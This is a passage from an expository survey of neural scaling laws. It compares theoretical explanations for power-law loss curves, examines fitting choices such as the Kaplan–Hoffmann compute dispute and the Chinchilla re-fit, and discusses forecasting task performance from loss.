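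They tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. They set the frequencies of the subtasks, with α at 0.4. The network learned each subtask rather suddenly after a plateau, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law, as the theory requires. The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes, but putting the measured learning times into the formula raises the prediction only to 0.35.

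*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason. It compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, each taking about the same time. With the same skill frequencies, the domino model gives an exponent of 0.4 for training steps. So even perfect knowledge of the data would not be enough to predict this exponent without also knowing how the network learns the skills during training.

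Nobody knows the frequencies of quanta in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on six models from Pythia, a public series of language models, and left out the seventh and largest because it did not fit the curve. By their theory, the frequencies should then fall with a slope of −1.083. To find the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, meaning the change that training on each token would make to the model's parameters. Some groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

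This agreement is weak evidence, because the same method gave a slope of −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4. The expected slope is also uncertain, because the exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit with no irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues added that term for the same six models and found an exponent almost twice as large, which would move the expected slope to about −1.16. The measurement is not precise enough to distinguish this slope from the one implied by 0.083.

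In the artificial task, the power law has to end once the network has learned all 500 subtasks. With text, it would continue until the quanta ran out or their frequencies stopped following the same power law, and the theory offers no way to find that point in advance.

### The geometry of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the geometry of the data. An image or a passage of text consists of many numbers, but it may vary in only a limited number of independent ways, d. The data then lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides this surface into small cells and fits a simple function in each one.

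Halving the width of every cell requires 2^d times as many cells, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. If the function is smooth and the network approximates it with straight pieces, this cuts the error within a cell to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. Loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), and the exponent is smaller when the data have more dimensions.

Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension d independently of the exponent, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's internal activity. When small networks imitated a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 inputs, 4 divided by the measured exponent came close to the measured dimension. The two values also agreed fairly well for simple image classifiers. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small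 version of GPT-2.

This mismatch is compatible with the theory, which gives only a lower limit for the exponent because a function with a simple structure can be easier to approximate than its dimension suggests. But with d at 90, any exponent above 0.044 satisfies the limit, including Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, which would correspond to just 12 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan also found a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of text, and suggest that one number may not describe the surface properly.

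The theory does help explain why scaling looks so regular. With 53 dimensions, a 100,000-fold increase in parameters makes each cell only about 20% narrower. Language models of very different sizes therefore represent their data at almost the same resolution, so we would expect a smooth curve over that range. But the same reasoning gives little support for extending the curve to much larger models. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the surface may have some thickness that only very large models can detect, much as a sheet of paper seems two-dimensional until one looks closely at its edge. The dimension would then rise and the curve would flatten.

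### From word counts to loss

Linguists noticed more than a century ago that the kth most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proves a series of theorems that lead from Zipf's law to neural scaling through two other regularities. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text of t words grows as t^v, where v is less than 1. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the total unpredictability of the text has a part that grows in proportion to t and a smaller part that grows as t^v.

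The smaller part reflects what a reader can learn from the text. After t words, the reader still finds the next words harder to predict than they need to be, by an amount that shrinks as 1/t^(1−v). If no model trained on only t words can remove this excess, a model's loss cannot fall faster than 1/t^(1−v) as its training data grows. Each theorem in the series has its own assumptions.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What it assumes |
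|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on the number of common words and the total share of rare ones | Zipf's law holds at every rank, within constant factors, with an exponent above 1 |
| 2 | New words appear no faster than a certain rate | Each word is independent of the others |
| 3 | New words appear no slower than a certain rate | The text's statistics stay the same throughout, and a word's appearance makes its return only so much more likely |
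| 4 | New words bring a minimum amount of new information | Text consists of references to facts, and each fact stays partly unpredictable until the text mentions it |
| 5 | Loss stays above a certain level for given data, parameters and compute | Hilberg's hypothesis holds in a suitable form, and parameters and compute limit how much information a model can contain |

The argument depends mostly on the fourth theorem, whose assumption is the least realistic. Dębowski describes that assumption as an abstraction of how language refers to facts, not a literal account of how people produce text. He also says that the fifth theorem's treatment of compute has a fragile justification. The third theorem allows for words coming in bursts, which weakens its result.

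The theorems set upper limits on the exponents but do not determine their values. Compression experiments on large collections of text suggest that v is about 0.8, which limits the data exponent to 0.2 and the parameter exponent to 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues' figures of 0.095 and 0.076 are well below these limits, but Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28 and 0.34 exceed them. If those are right, either v is 0.72 or less for their training text, or the text does not meet the theorems' assumptions. Zipf's law does not determine v either. In the simplest case v is one divided by the Zipf exponent, so the textbook exponent of exactly 1 would make v equal 1, and more data would bring no improvement.

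*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts a value for the data exponent. It starts from the correlation between two tokens, which weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^β (a different β from the one in the loss formula). In a dataset of P tokens, random variation hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so the greatest distance over which a model can learn correlations grows as P^(1/(2β)). When a model can use n tokens of preceding text, its uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as 1/n^γ. Setting n to the greatest learnable distance gives a loss that falls towards its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)).

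For example, with round values of 0.3 for γ and 0.9 for β, the exponent is 0.17. A model would need about 3.5 times as much text to use connections twice as far back, and this would remove 19% of its reducible loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained two types of model on each dataset and found that loss fell at close to the predicted rate. A more demanding check compared different context lengths. A model's loss depends on how many preceding tokens it can use, so each context length has its own curve of loss against data. The theory implies that rescaling these curves using γ and β makes them all coincide, and they did so to a good approximation.

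This is the closest anyone has come to predicting an exponent from the text alone. But γ cannot be measured over long distances by counting words, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the model they had trained on the most data. Their estimates were similar across three network designs, which suggests that γ describes the text rather than the network. Still, a forecaster would have to train a fairly large model before making the prediction.

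The derivation also depends on two testable conditions. The model's context window must be much longer than the distance over which it can learn connections, and the model must learn short-range patterns quickly. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail the second. Their theory covers only the case where data are the limiting factor, so it gives no exponent for parameters or compute.

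### Power laws without power laws in the data

The theories of quanta and word statistics all attribute the power law in a model's loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need one. They built a random graph, a network of 8,192 points in which every pair had the same chance of being linked, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They then trained a small transformer, the standard type of language model, to predict the next point. Neither the graph nor the sequences contained a power law, but the model's loss still followed one, both as the model grew and as it trained on more data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves did.

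The result for data is less surprising than it sounds, because a program that only counted how often each point followed another would also improve as a power law. Its exponent would be 1, since random errors in the counts shrink as the sample grows, compared with 0.75 for the transformer. The result for model size is harder to explain, and Barkeshli and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. They suggest that larger networks may be easier to train, or that power laws may develop inside the network even when the data have none.

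They then moved from random sequences towards real language in steps, using two-layer transformers throughout.

| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each word depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
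| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents fall as the sequences become more like real language, so the data clearly affect scaling even if they need not follow a power law themselves. This somewhat supports Beren Millidge's view that scaling laws come mainly from the dataset and not the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues also found evidence for this view, since transformers and an older type of network had very similar exponents.

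But other results from the same experiments count against a strong version of that view. When the network was set up differently and some other training settings were changed, the parameter exponent for the same web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. The results on random graphs also depended on a careful search for the best training settings. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that ideal training at every size might remove the power law in model size, because small models are often limited by how well they learn rather than by what they could represent. The shape of the curve would then partly reflect the limits of current training methods.

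*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes another way to get a power law without assuming one. It treats learning as a search in which the network must pass barriers of different heights. If barriers become exponentially rarer with height, and the time needed to pass one grows exponentially with its height, these times follow a power law.

### The claim that the exponents are fixed

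Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the details of the data hardly affect the exponents for current language models. They write the loss as the irreducible loss plus three terms, one each for training time, network width and network depth. Each term has a fixed exponent and a coefficient that depends on the data and the design.

The training term is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Liu and Gore argue that softmax weakens the training signal as predictions become more definite, at a rate that gives the exponent of one third. The width term is inversely proportional to width, because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference between features decreases as the network gets wider. The depth term is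 inversely proportional to depth, on the argument that many layers make similar corrections, whose errors average out.

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as the cube root of the parameters, so the exponent for model size is also one third. If compute is divided optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute is one sixth. A hundredfold increase in compute would then leave 46% of the reducible loss, compared with 50% in the worked example based on Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

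If Liu and Gore are right, better methods and data would lower the curve without making it steeper. The gains could still be large, since with an exponent of one sixth, halving the compute coefficient has the same effect as a 64-fold increase in compute. Forecasters could rely on the slope, and most of their uncertainty would concern the coefficients.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time to four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. In most of their other comparisons, they fixed the exponents in advance and showed that the formula fits well, which is a weaker test. They excluded Chinchilla runs with too little training, which did not follow the formula, and they acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes for them to conclude much about width and depth. They present the idea as a hypothesis that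 needs more verification.

The hypothesis also conflicts with the work on language statistics. Liu and Gore note that Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, well below one third. They suggest that both could be right if the text sets the exponent early in training and softmax sets it later, once predictions become more definite. The random graphs may also fall outside the claim, because each point had about 13 equally likely successors, so the predictions could never become very definite. These replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute until someone can say in advance which stage a model is in.

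### What a good fit can confirm

Rare skills, geometry, word statistics, barriers in training and the behaviour of softmax can all produce a power law. Observing a power law is therefore evidence against theories that predict another shape, such as an exponential curve, but it does little to show which of these explanations is correct.

The value of the exponent is more informative, but most of the theories came after the measurements they explain. Sharma and Kaplan already knew the exponent for language models when they compared it with their theory. Michaud and colleagues used the measured exponent to work out how frequent the quanta should be. Liu and Gore fitted Chinchilla losses that had been public for years. Recovering a known number still gives a theory some support if the theory has no adjustable constants, as with the exponent of one third. But theorists with several plausible mechanisms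 to choose from will probably find one that gives roughly the right answer.

Predictions about things other than the overall curve can distinguish the theories better. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, changing the text so that γ or β changes should shift the data exponent by a calculable amount. Under Liu and Gore's hypothesis, the same change should affect only the coefficients, at least late in training. An experiment with large models and two very different kinds of text could decide between them. The quantization model requires its skills to appear abruptly, but Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of most tokens in real text improve gradually as models grow. They suggest that several quanta contribute to each prediction, though they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

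Which explanation is right matters most when developers begin to run out of new text. If scaling depends on learning increasingly rare patterns, the curve should eventually flatten as models train repeatedly on the same text. Liu and Gore argue instead that the number of training steps is the limit, and that developers may be able to keep reducing loss by reusing data if it is good and varied enough.

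Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about the lack of an agreed theory. They point out that technology has often come before the science that explains it. Engineers built steam engines before they had a theory of thermodynamics, and aeroplanes developed by trial and error helped motivate the theory of aerodynamics. On this view, scaling laws are at a normal early stage, much as Kepler's laws were before Newton.

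The comparison with the steam engine is a good reason to keep looking for a theory, and it shows that people can use a regularity productively without one. But it is less encouraging for forecasters. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which an engine works limit its efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 100°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most 21% of that heat into work, however well it is built. Engineers had already spent a century improving their engines without knowing that such a limit existed, and they could not have worked out where it was from the record of those improvements.

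Not every regularity is eventually explained. Dębowski notes that Zipf's law still has no single accepted explanation, although linguists have proposed many, from random typing to the tendency of common words to become more common. Neural scaling laws are easier to experiment on, so an accepted explanation is more likely, but they too could go without one for a long time.

### Loss and abilities

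All of these theories are about average loss, and most do not predict particular abilities. A finer division of the data surface or a longer usable context should improve prediction in general, but a forecaster cannot infer from either whether a model will be able to find an error in a proof. Liu and Gore's formula does not take the content of the text into account.

The quantization model comes closest to forecasting particular abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. In the example with α at 0.4, a skill 25 times rarer than another takes 25 times as much data and ten times as many parameters to learn. Applying this to a real ability would require identifying the skills it depends on and measuring their frequencies. The existing method for identifying skills has produced only rough groups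 of tokens from a very small model. The quantization model also treats skills as independent, but many abilities probably build on others.

Even a complete list of frequencies would not show which abilities matter to people. In the same example, the 10,000th quantum helps with fewer than one token in a million, so learning it lowers the average loss by less than a millionth of a unit. The effect on the loss curve would be the same whether that quantum was an obscure spelling or a step needed to write a working program.

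## Fitting a power law and extending it to larger models

Forecasters have to estimate the constants of a scaling law from small training runs because no accepted theory predicts them. They must decide which runs to include, what to count as a parameter, which formula to fit and how to measure its error on each result. These choices may barely change the curve within the range of the small models but can change it greatly outside that range.

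### Choices that move the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways, using largely the same runs. First, they found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and noted its model size. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the standard formula to the final losses and calculated the best division from its constants. The second and third methods give nearly the same estimates for small models, but the estimates diverge as the models grow.

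| Parameters | Best number of tokens, from fixed budgets | Best number of tokens, from the fitted formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion | 1.2 |
| 10 billion | 219.5 billion | 410.1 billion | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion | 3.6 |
| 10 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,425.5 trillion | 4.9 |

Much of the divergence came from a fitting mistake that other researchers found two years later. The 20% difference at 400 million parameters gave little indication of it.

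The forecast also depends on which runs are fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their best runs did not lie on a perfectly straight line, so a line fitted to the smallest third of those runs gives a different forecast from one fitted to the largest third. They left this curvature for later work.

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as a parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes calculated from the models' dimensions. This hardly matters, because an error of the same percentage in every model changes only the coefficient A, not the exponent. But when they deliberately added the same number of parameters to every model, or subtracted it, the fitted exponent α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. The largest change in size was 40 million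 parameters, about 0.25% of the largest model but nearly as much as the whole of the smallest. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds despite sizeable errors, and their results support this. The exponent is more sensitive to such errors, and a long extrapolation depends more on the exponent than on that rule.

The choice of formula has a larger effect. A pure power law like that of Kaplan and colleagues has a constant slope on logarithmic axes, but if the loss has a floor, the curve flattens as the loss approaches it. The slope is then the exponent of the reducible loss multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. With a realistic exponent of 0.178 and floor of 1.817, the slope is about 0.05 at a loss of 2.5, which is the figure that studies without a floor usually report, and 0.014 at a loss of 1.97. A forecaster who fitted a straight line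 around 2.5 and extended it to 1.97 would overestimate the rate of improvement there more than threefold.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, recommend that all such studies include a floor, but *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still fits loss against compute without one.

A close fit to the existing runs is a poor guide to how well a formula will extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas by their R², the share of the variation in the results that a formula accounts for, and by their errors outside the fitted range. In one comparison, two versions of its own formula had an R² of 0.995 and 0.996, but the version with the higher R² had nearly four times the error in the most distant extrapolation. In another comparison, the modification that distinguishes these two versions cut the standard formula's error by two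 thirds without changing its R².

The last choice is the error measure. The usual one squares each miss, which gives the largest misses most of the influence. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, these came mainly from the runs with the least compute, so the team used the Huber loss, which squares misses below a threshold, here about 0.1%, and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. With a higher threshold, the formula matched the small runs too closely and predicted larger runs poorly. The error measure therefore also determines which models the curve matches best, and a forecaster should want those to be the largest ones.

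### Kaplan against Hoffmann

The disagreement over how to divide compute is a well-studied case of a smooth fit that extrapolated badly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated C^0.50. With a thousand times the compute, the first rule implies a model 155 times larger and the second implies one about 32 times larger.

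Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules by training two models at 10^21 FLOP, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size given by the older rule, and one with 2.80 billion, close to the size given by their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new rule was equivalent to a 1.75-fold increase in compute at the scale of GPT-2 and a fourfold increase at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The error in the older rule therefore had a larger effect the further the rule was extrapolated.

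Hoffmann's team blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training adjustments and normally shrinks them towards the end. Later work has not supported this explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the set-up step by step. On one collection of web text, the exponent for the best model size fell as follows.

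| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older study | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

(The older study's own figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Kaplan and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over about the first 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For a small model on a small budget, this warm-up was longer than the best length for the whole training run. They gave every model the same large batch size, the amount of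 text processed in each training step, so small models took only a few hundred steps. Learning-rate decay made little difference, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without it.

Pearce and Song's simpler explanation is that the older study left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into numbers. They generated artificial training curves from the standard formula for 20 model sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and then left out the embedding parameters as the older study had. The exponent came to 0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.78 with a later set. Embeddings make up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters but a negligible part of a very large one, so leaving them out bends the curve at small sizes, and a power law fitted across the bend has the wrong slope.

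The two studies disagree about how much else was wrong. Pearce and Song found that training schedules barely mattered, whereas Porian and colleagues had to change both the warm-up and the tuning to close the gap. Porian and colleagues' step-by-step account has stronger experimental support, since Pearce and Song's test used models of at most 4.6 million parameters. On either account, the errors were mainly in the smallest models and changed the slope of the whole fitted line. They could not be detected from the quality of the fit, since the faulty reproduction had an R² of 0.999 and the corrected version had 0.997.

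### The re-fit of Hoffmann's data

The rule for dividing compute had been corrected, but the formula for loss could still be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit of the standard formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour. The recovered losses were accurate to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers, in which the model had very little training text for its size, and minimised the same Huber loss as the original study. Their constants clearly differed from the original ones, especially the floor and the exponent for data.

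They found two causes. First, the published paper rounds the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, a difference of 0.0049. A typical run used about 100 billion tokens, and 100 billion raised to the power 0.0049 is 1.13, so the rounded formula makes the data penalty 13% too high. Second, the original team's search for the best constants stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers too small. One of the lead authors confirmed this second cause.

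The early stop also explains why the original paper gave such a narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent for the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require over 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. Each time the team repeated the fit on a resampled set of runs, the algorithm hardly moved from its starting point, so the estimates were all similar. The re-fit gives an interval about 50 times wider.

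Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, but their published constants imply that about 70 would be best for a model like it. The re-fitted constants imply about 20, which supports the team's choice and agrees with their other two methods. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### How much compute halves the reducible loss

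One way to compare the two sets of constants is to calculate by what factor compute must grow to halve the reducible loss. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and data as C^(α/(α+β)). The penalties A/N^α and B/D^β then both shrink as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β), so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | The same, unrounded | Re-fit |
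|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| γ | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the size and data | 1.814 | 1.806 | 1.886 |

Under the re-fit, halving the reducible loss takes little more than half as much extra compute as under the original fit, but there is less reducible loss to remove. The unrounded original constants predict that a hundredfold increase in compute, divided equally, would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.115, while the re-fit predicts a drop of only 0.088. A higher floor goes with larger exponents because the rest of the curve has to fall faster to pass through the same points.

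The re-fit puts the floor on loss at 1.817, so according to it, no model of any size could reach the 1.814 that the published constants predict for the larger model.

The re-fit is uncertain. Its floor has a standard error of 0.03, and its exponents have standard errors of about 0.02. The halving factor becomes 62 if both exponents are 0.02 lower and 40 if both are 0.02 higher. Restoring the five outliers, out of 245 runs, raises the floor to 1.89 and lowers the halving factor to 35, so they affect the forecast more than the standard errors suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts, and these have an even larger effect. With the data exponent held at its re-fitted value, their range for α gives halving factors from 28 to 217.

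### Bends that leave no trace

All these calculations assume that the standard formula has the right shape. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a more flexible one, which joins several power laws end to end with a smooth transition, or break, between each pair. With a single break, the formula is

y = c + a·x^(−b) · (1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−s·Δb)

Here y is the loss or error rate, x is compute or another input, c is the floor and e is the value of x at the break. The reducible loss falls with exponent b when x is far below e, because the expression in the large brackets is then close to 1, and with exponent b + Δb when x is far above e. The constant s sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds a factor of the same form, with three more constants.

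The formula can quantify Goodman's problem of the curve that bends later, because it lets us calculate how much a future break would affect the losses we measure now. Suppose that the reducible loss now falls with an exponent of 0.178, that a gradual break (s = 1) will reduce this to 0.078, and that the break lies at 100 times the compute of the largest existing run. The break would raise that run's reducible loss by only 0.1%. For a model like Chinchilla, this is less than 0.0002 nats, while the losses in the re-fit were accurate only to about 0.01. Yet at 10,000 times the compute of the largest run, the reducible loss would be 59% higher than the unbroken curve predicts. A sharper break would affect the largest run's loss even less.

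More flexible formulas have the same problem. Researchers choose the number of breaks by fitting the formula to some of their data and checking it against the rest, so they can count only breaks that the data already cover. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges that, with enough segments, its formula can fit any smooth curve. It also reports that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates accurately. The added flexibility helps when existing runs have already passed a break, because a single power law would average the slopes before and after it.

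### Forecasts with a spread of curves

A forecaster who cannot tell which curve is right can at least report a range. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a small transformer to do this. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, some plain, some with up to three breaks, and some that fall, rise and fall again (double descent), and trained the network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Given the start of a real curve, the network returns a probability distribution for each later point. The method is Bayesian because the artificial curves represent what the forecaster believes about scaling before seeing any results.

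They tested it on finished curves by hiding the later part of each. Most curves plot performance against the amount of training data. The errors below are root-mean-square differences in the logarithm, which are roughly percentage errors when they are this small.

| Real curves | Power law with a floor | Broken power law | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from image classification | 8.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
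| 44 from language tasks and small language models | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 192 from a large collection of language models | 5.5% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| 16 with double descent | 11.4% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

(The power law's figure for the 192 curves leaves out a few on which the fit failed.)

The network did best overall, but on the few curves that plot language-modelling performance against data, the ordinary power law with a floor had a lower error (0.10%, against 0.13% for the network). Lee and colleagues suggest that these curves are so simple that allowing for stranger shapes only reduces accuracy. The broken power law did worse than the ordinary one on the large collection, so unneeded flexibility can increase error.

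The spread was less reliable than the central forecast. On the large collection, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the best conventional Bayesian fit. A squared gap of 0.06 means a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, so a nominal 90% range may contain far fewer than 90% of the results. A learned method can do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a different network to forecast accuracy on test questions, and its 80% range contained 77.6% of the results.

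A more serious problem for long-range forecasts is that the spread leaves out most future bends by design. If an artificial curve was falling at the point where the network had to start predicting, Lee and colleagues made sure it had no later bends. They argue that almost anything could happen after an unexpected bend, so allowing for one would make the ranges uselessly wide. This choice is sensible for planning the next run, but a range for a model thousands of times larger is conditional on the curve not bending.

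### Predictions made before the result

When researchers test a forecasting method on finished curves, they can adjust it after seeing how well it does. Predictions made in advance avoid this problem, and the best-known example is OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. The models used to forecast its loss were trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that the smallest used about one ten-billionth. The fit therefore covered roughly six orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI extended it by four more. The technical report shows GPT-4 on the predicted curve, but its text gives no figure for the error.

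Predicting total loss accurately is a weaker test than it sounds, because most of a large model's loss is the floor. The original constants and the re-fit give losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 3%. A forecaster could predict total loss to within 3% with either set and still not know whether halving the reducible loss takes 49 or 88 times the compute.

Before training had finished, OpenAI registered a forecast of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that the size of this average shrinks roughly as a power of compute. The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems. It divided the rest into six groups by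 difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one the report plots, and the main miss was on the easiest group.

In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so extending those results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cites the task as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict.

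Hu and colleagues later tested a wider range of models, although the runs were already finished. They fitted S-shaped curves and broken power laws to models of up to 1 billion parameters, then applied the fitted curves to other families, with models of up to 12 billion. The errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of the original models, even though they supplied the true loss at every point. OpenAI succeeded under much easier conditions, with one company's methods and one family of models.

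### One step ahead and two steps ahead

GPT-4's loss is good evidence that the curve for OpenAI's methods did not bend much over the four orders of magnitude the forecast covered. It is not evidence against a curve that bends just beyond GPT-4.

When a power law holds over one increase in compute, how much that should raise confidence in the next depends on what the two increases have in common. Suppose a forecaster thinks each ten-thousandfold increase has a 10% chance of containing a bend, independently of the others. The chance of getting through two increases without a bend is then 81%. Once the first has succeeded, the chance of getting through both rises to 90%, but only because the first is over, and the chance for the second is still 90%, as it was before.

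The forecaster learns more if the risk is unknown but the same at every step, because each success is then a reason to think the risk is low. If every level of risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, one success raises the chance of getting through the next step from one half to two thirds, and ten successes would raise it to eleven twelfths. On this assumption, a long record of successful forecasts would be good evidence that the next one will succeed, but a single success is much weaker evidence.

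There are also reasons to doubt that the steps are alike. A further ten-thousandfold increase in compute, divided equally between model size and data, needs 100 times as much text, and a laboratory may have to repeat old text or generate new text to get it. Small errors in the constants also have a larger effect the further the forecast extends. Predictions from the original and re-fitted constants differ by 0.05 for Chinchilla, by 0.08 with a hundred times the compute, and eventually by 0.12, the difference between their floors.

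The finished model helps the next forecast more by adding a data point than by confirming the last forecast. Including its loss in the fit shortens the extrapolation to the next model, and the largest run gives the best available measurement of how much the curve has started to flatten. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. If developers published a series of these predictions, including the failed ones, outsiders could estimate how often the curve bends from one model to the next.

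## From lower loss to task performance

To predict a model's performance on a particular task from its forecast loss, a forecaster also needs to know how loss relates to the score on that task. This relation has been a much less reliable basis for prediction than the loss curve.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can acquire a rarely needed skill while its loss hardly changes. Loss also falls with every small gain in the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, whereas many tests give credit only for a complete and correct answer.

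### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^30. A 10% relative increase in per-token accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.99, therefore raises the success rate on the task about 17-fold, from roughly 4% to 74%.

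The same calculation works with loss. If ℓ is the loss on each answer token, the probability of the right token is e^(−ℓ) and the success rate is e^(−30ℓ). Halving ℓ replaces the success rate with its square root.

| Loss per answer token | Probability of each right token | Wrong tokens per 30, on average | Success with 5 tokens | Success with 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 9.9 | 14% | 0.0006% |
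| 0.2 | 82% | 5.4 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.9 | 61% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 0.7 | 88% | 47% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 0.4 | 94% | 69% |

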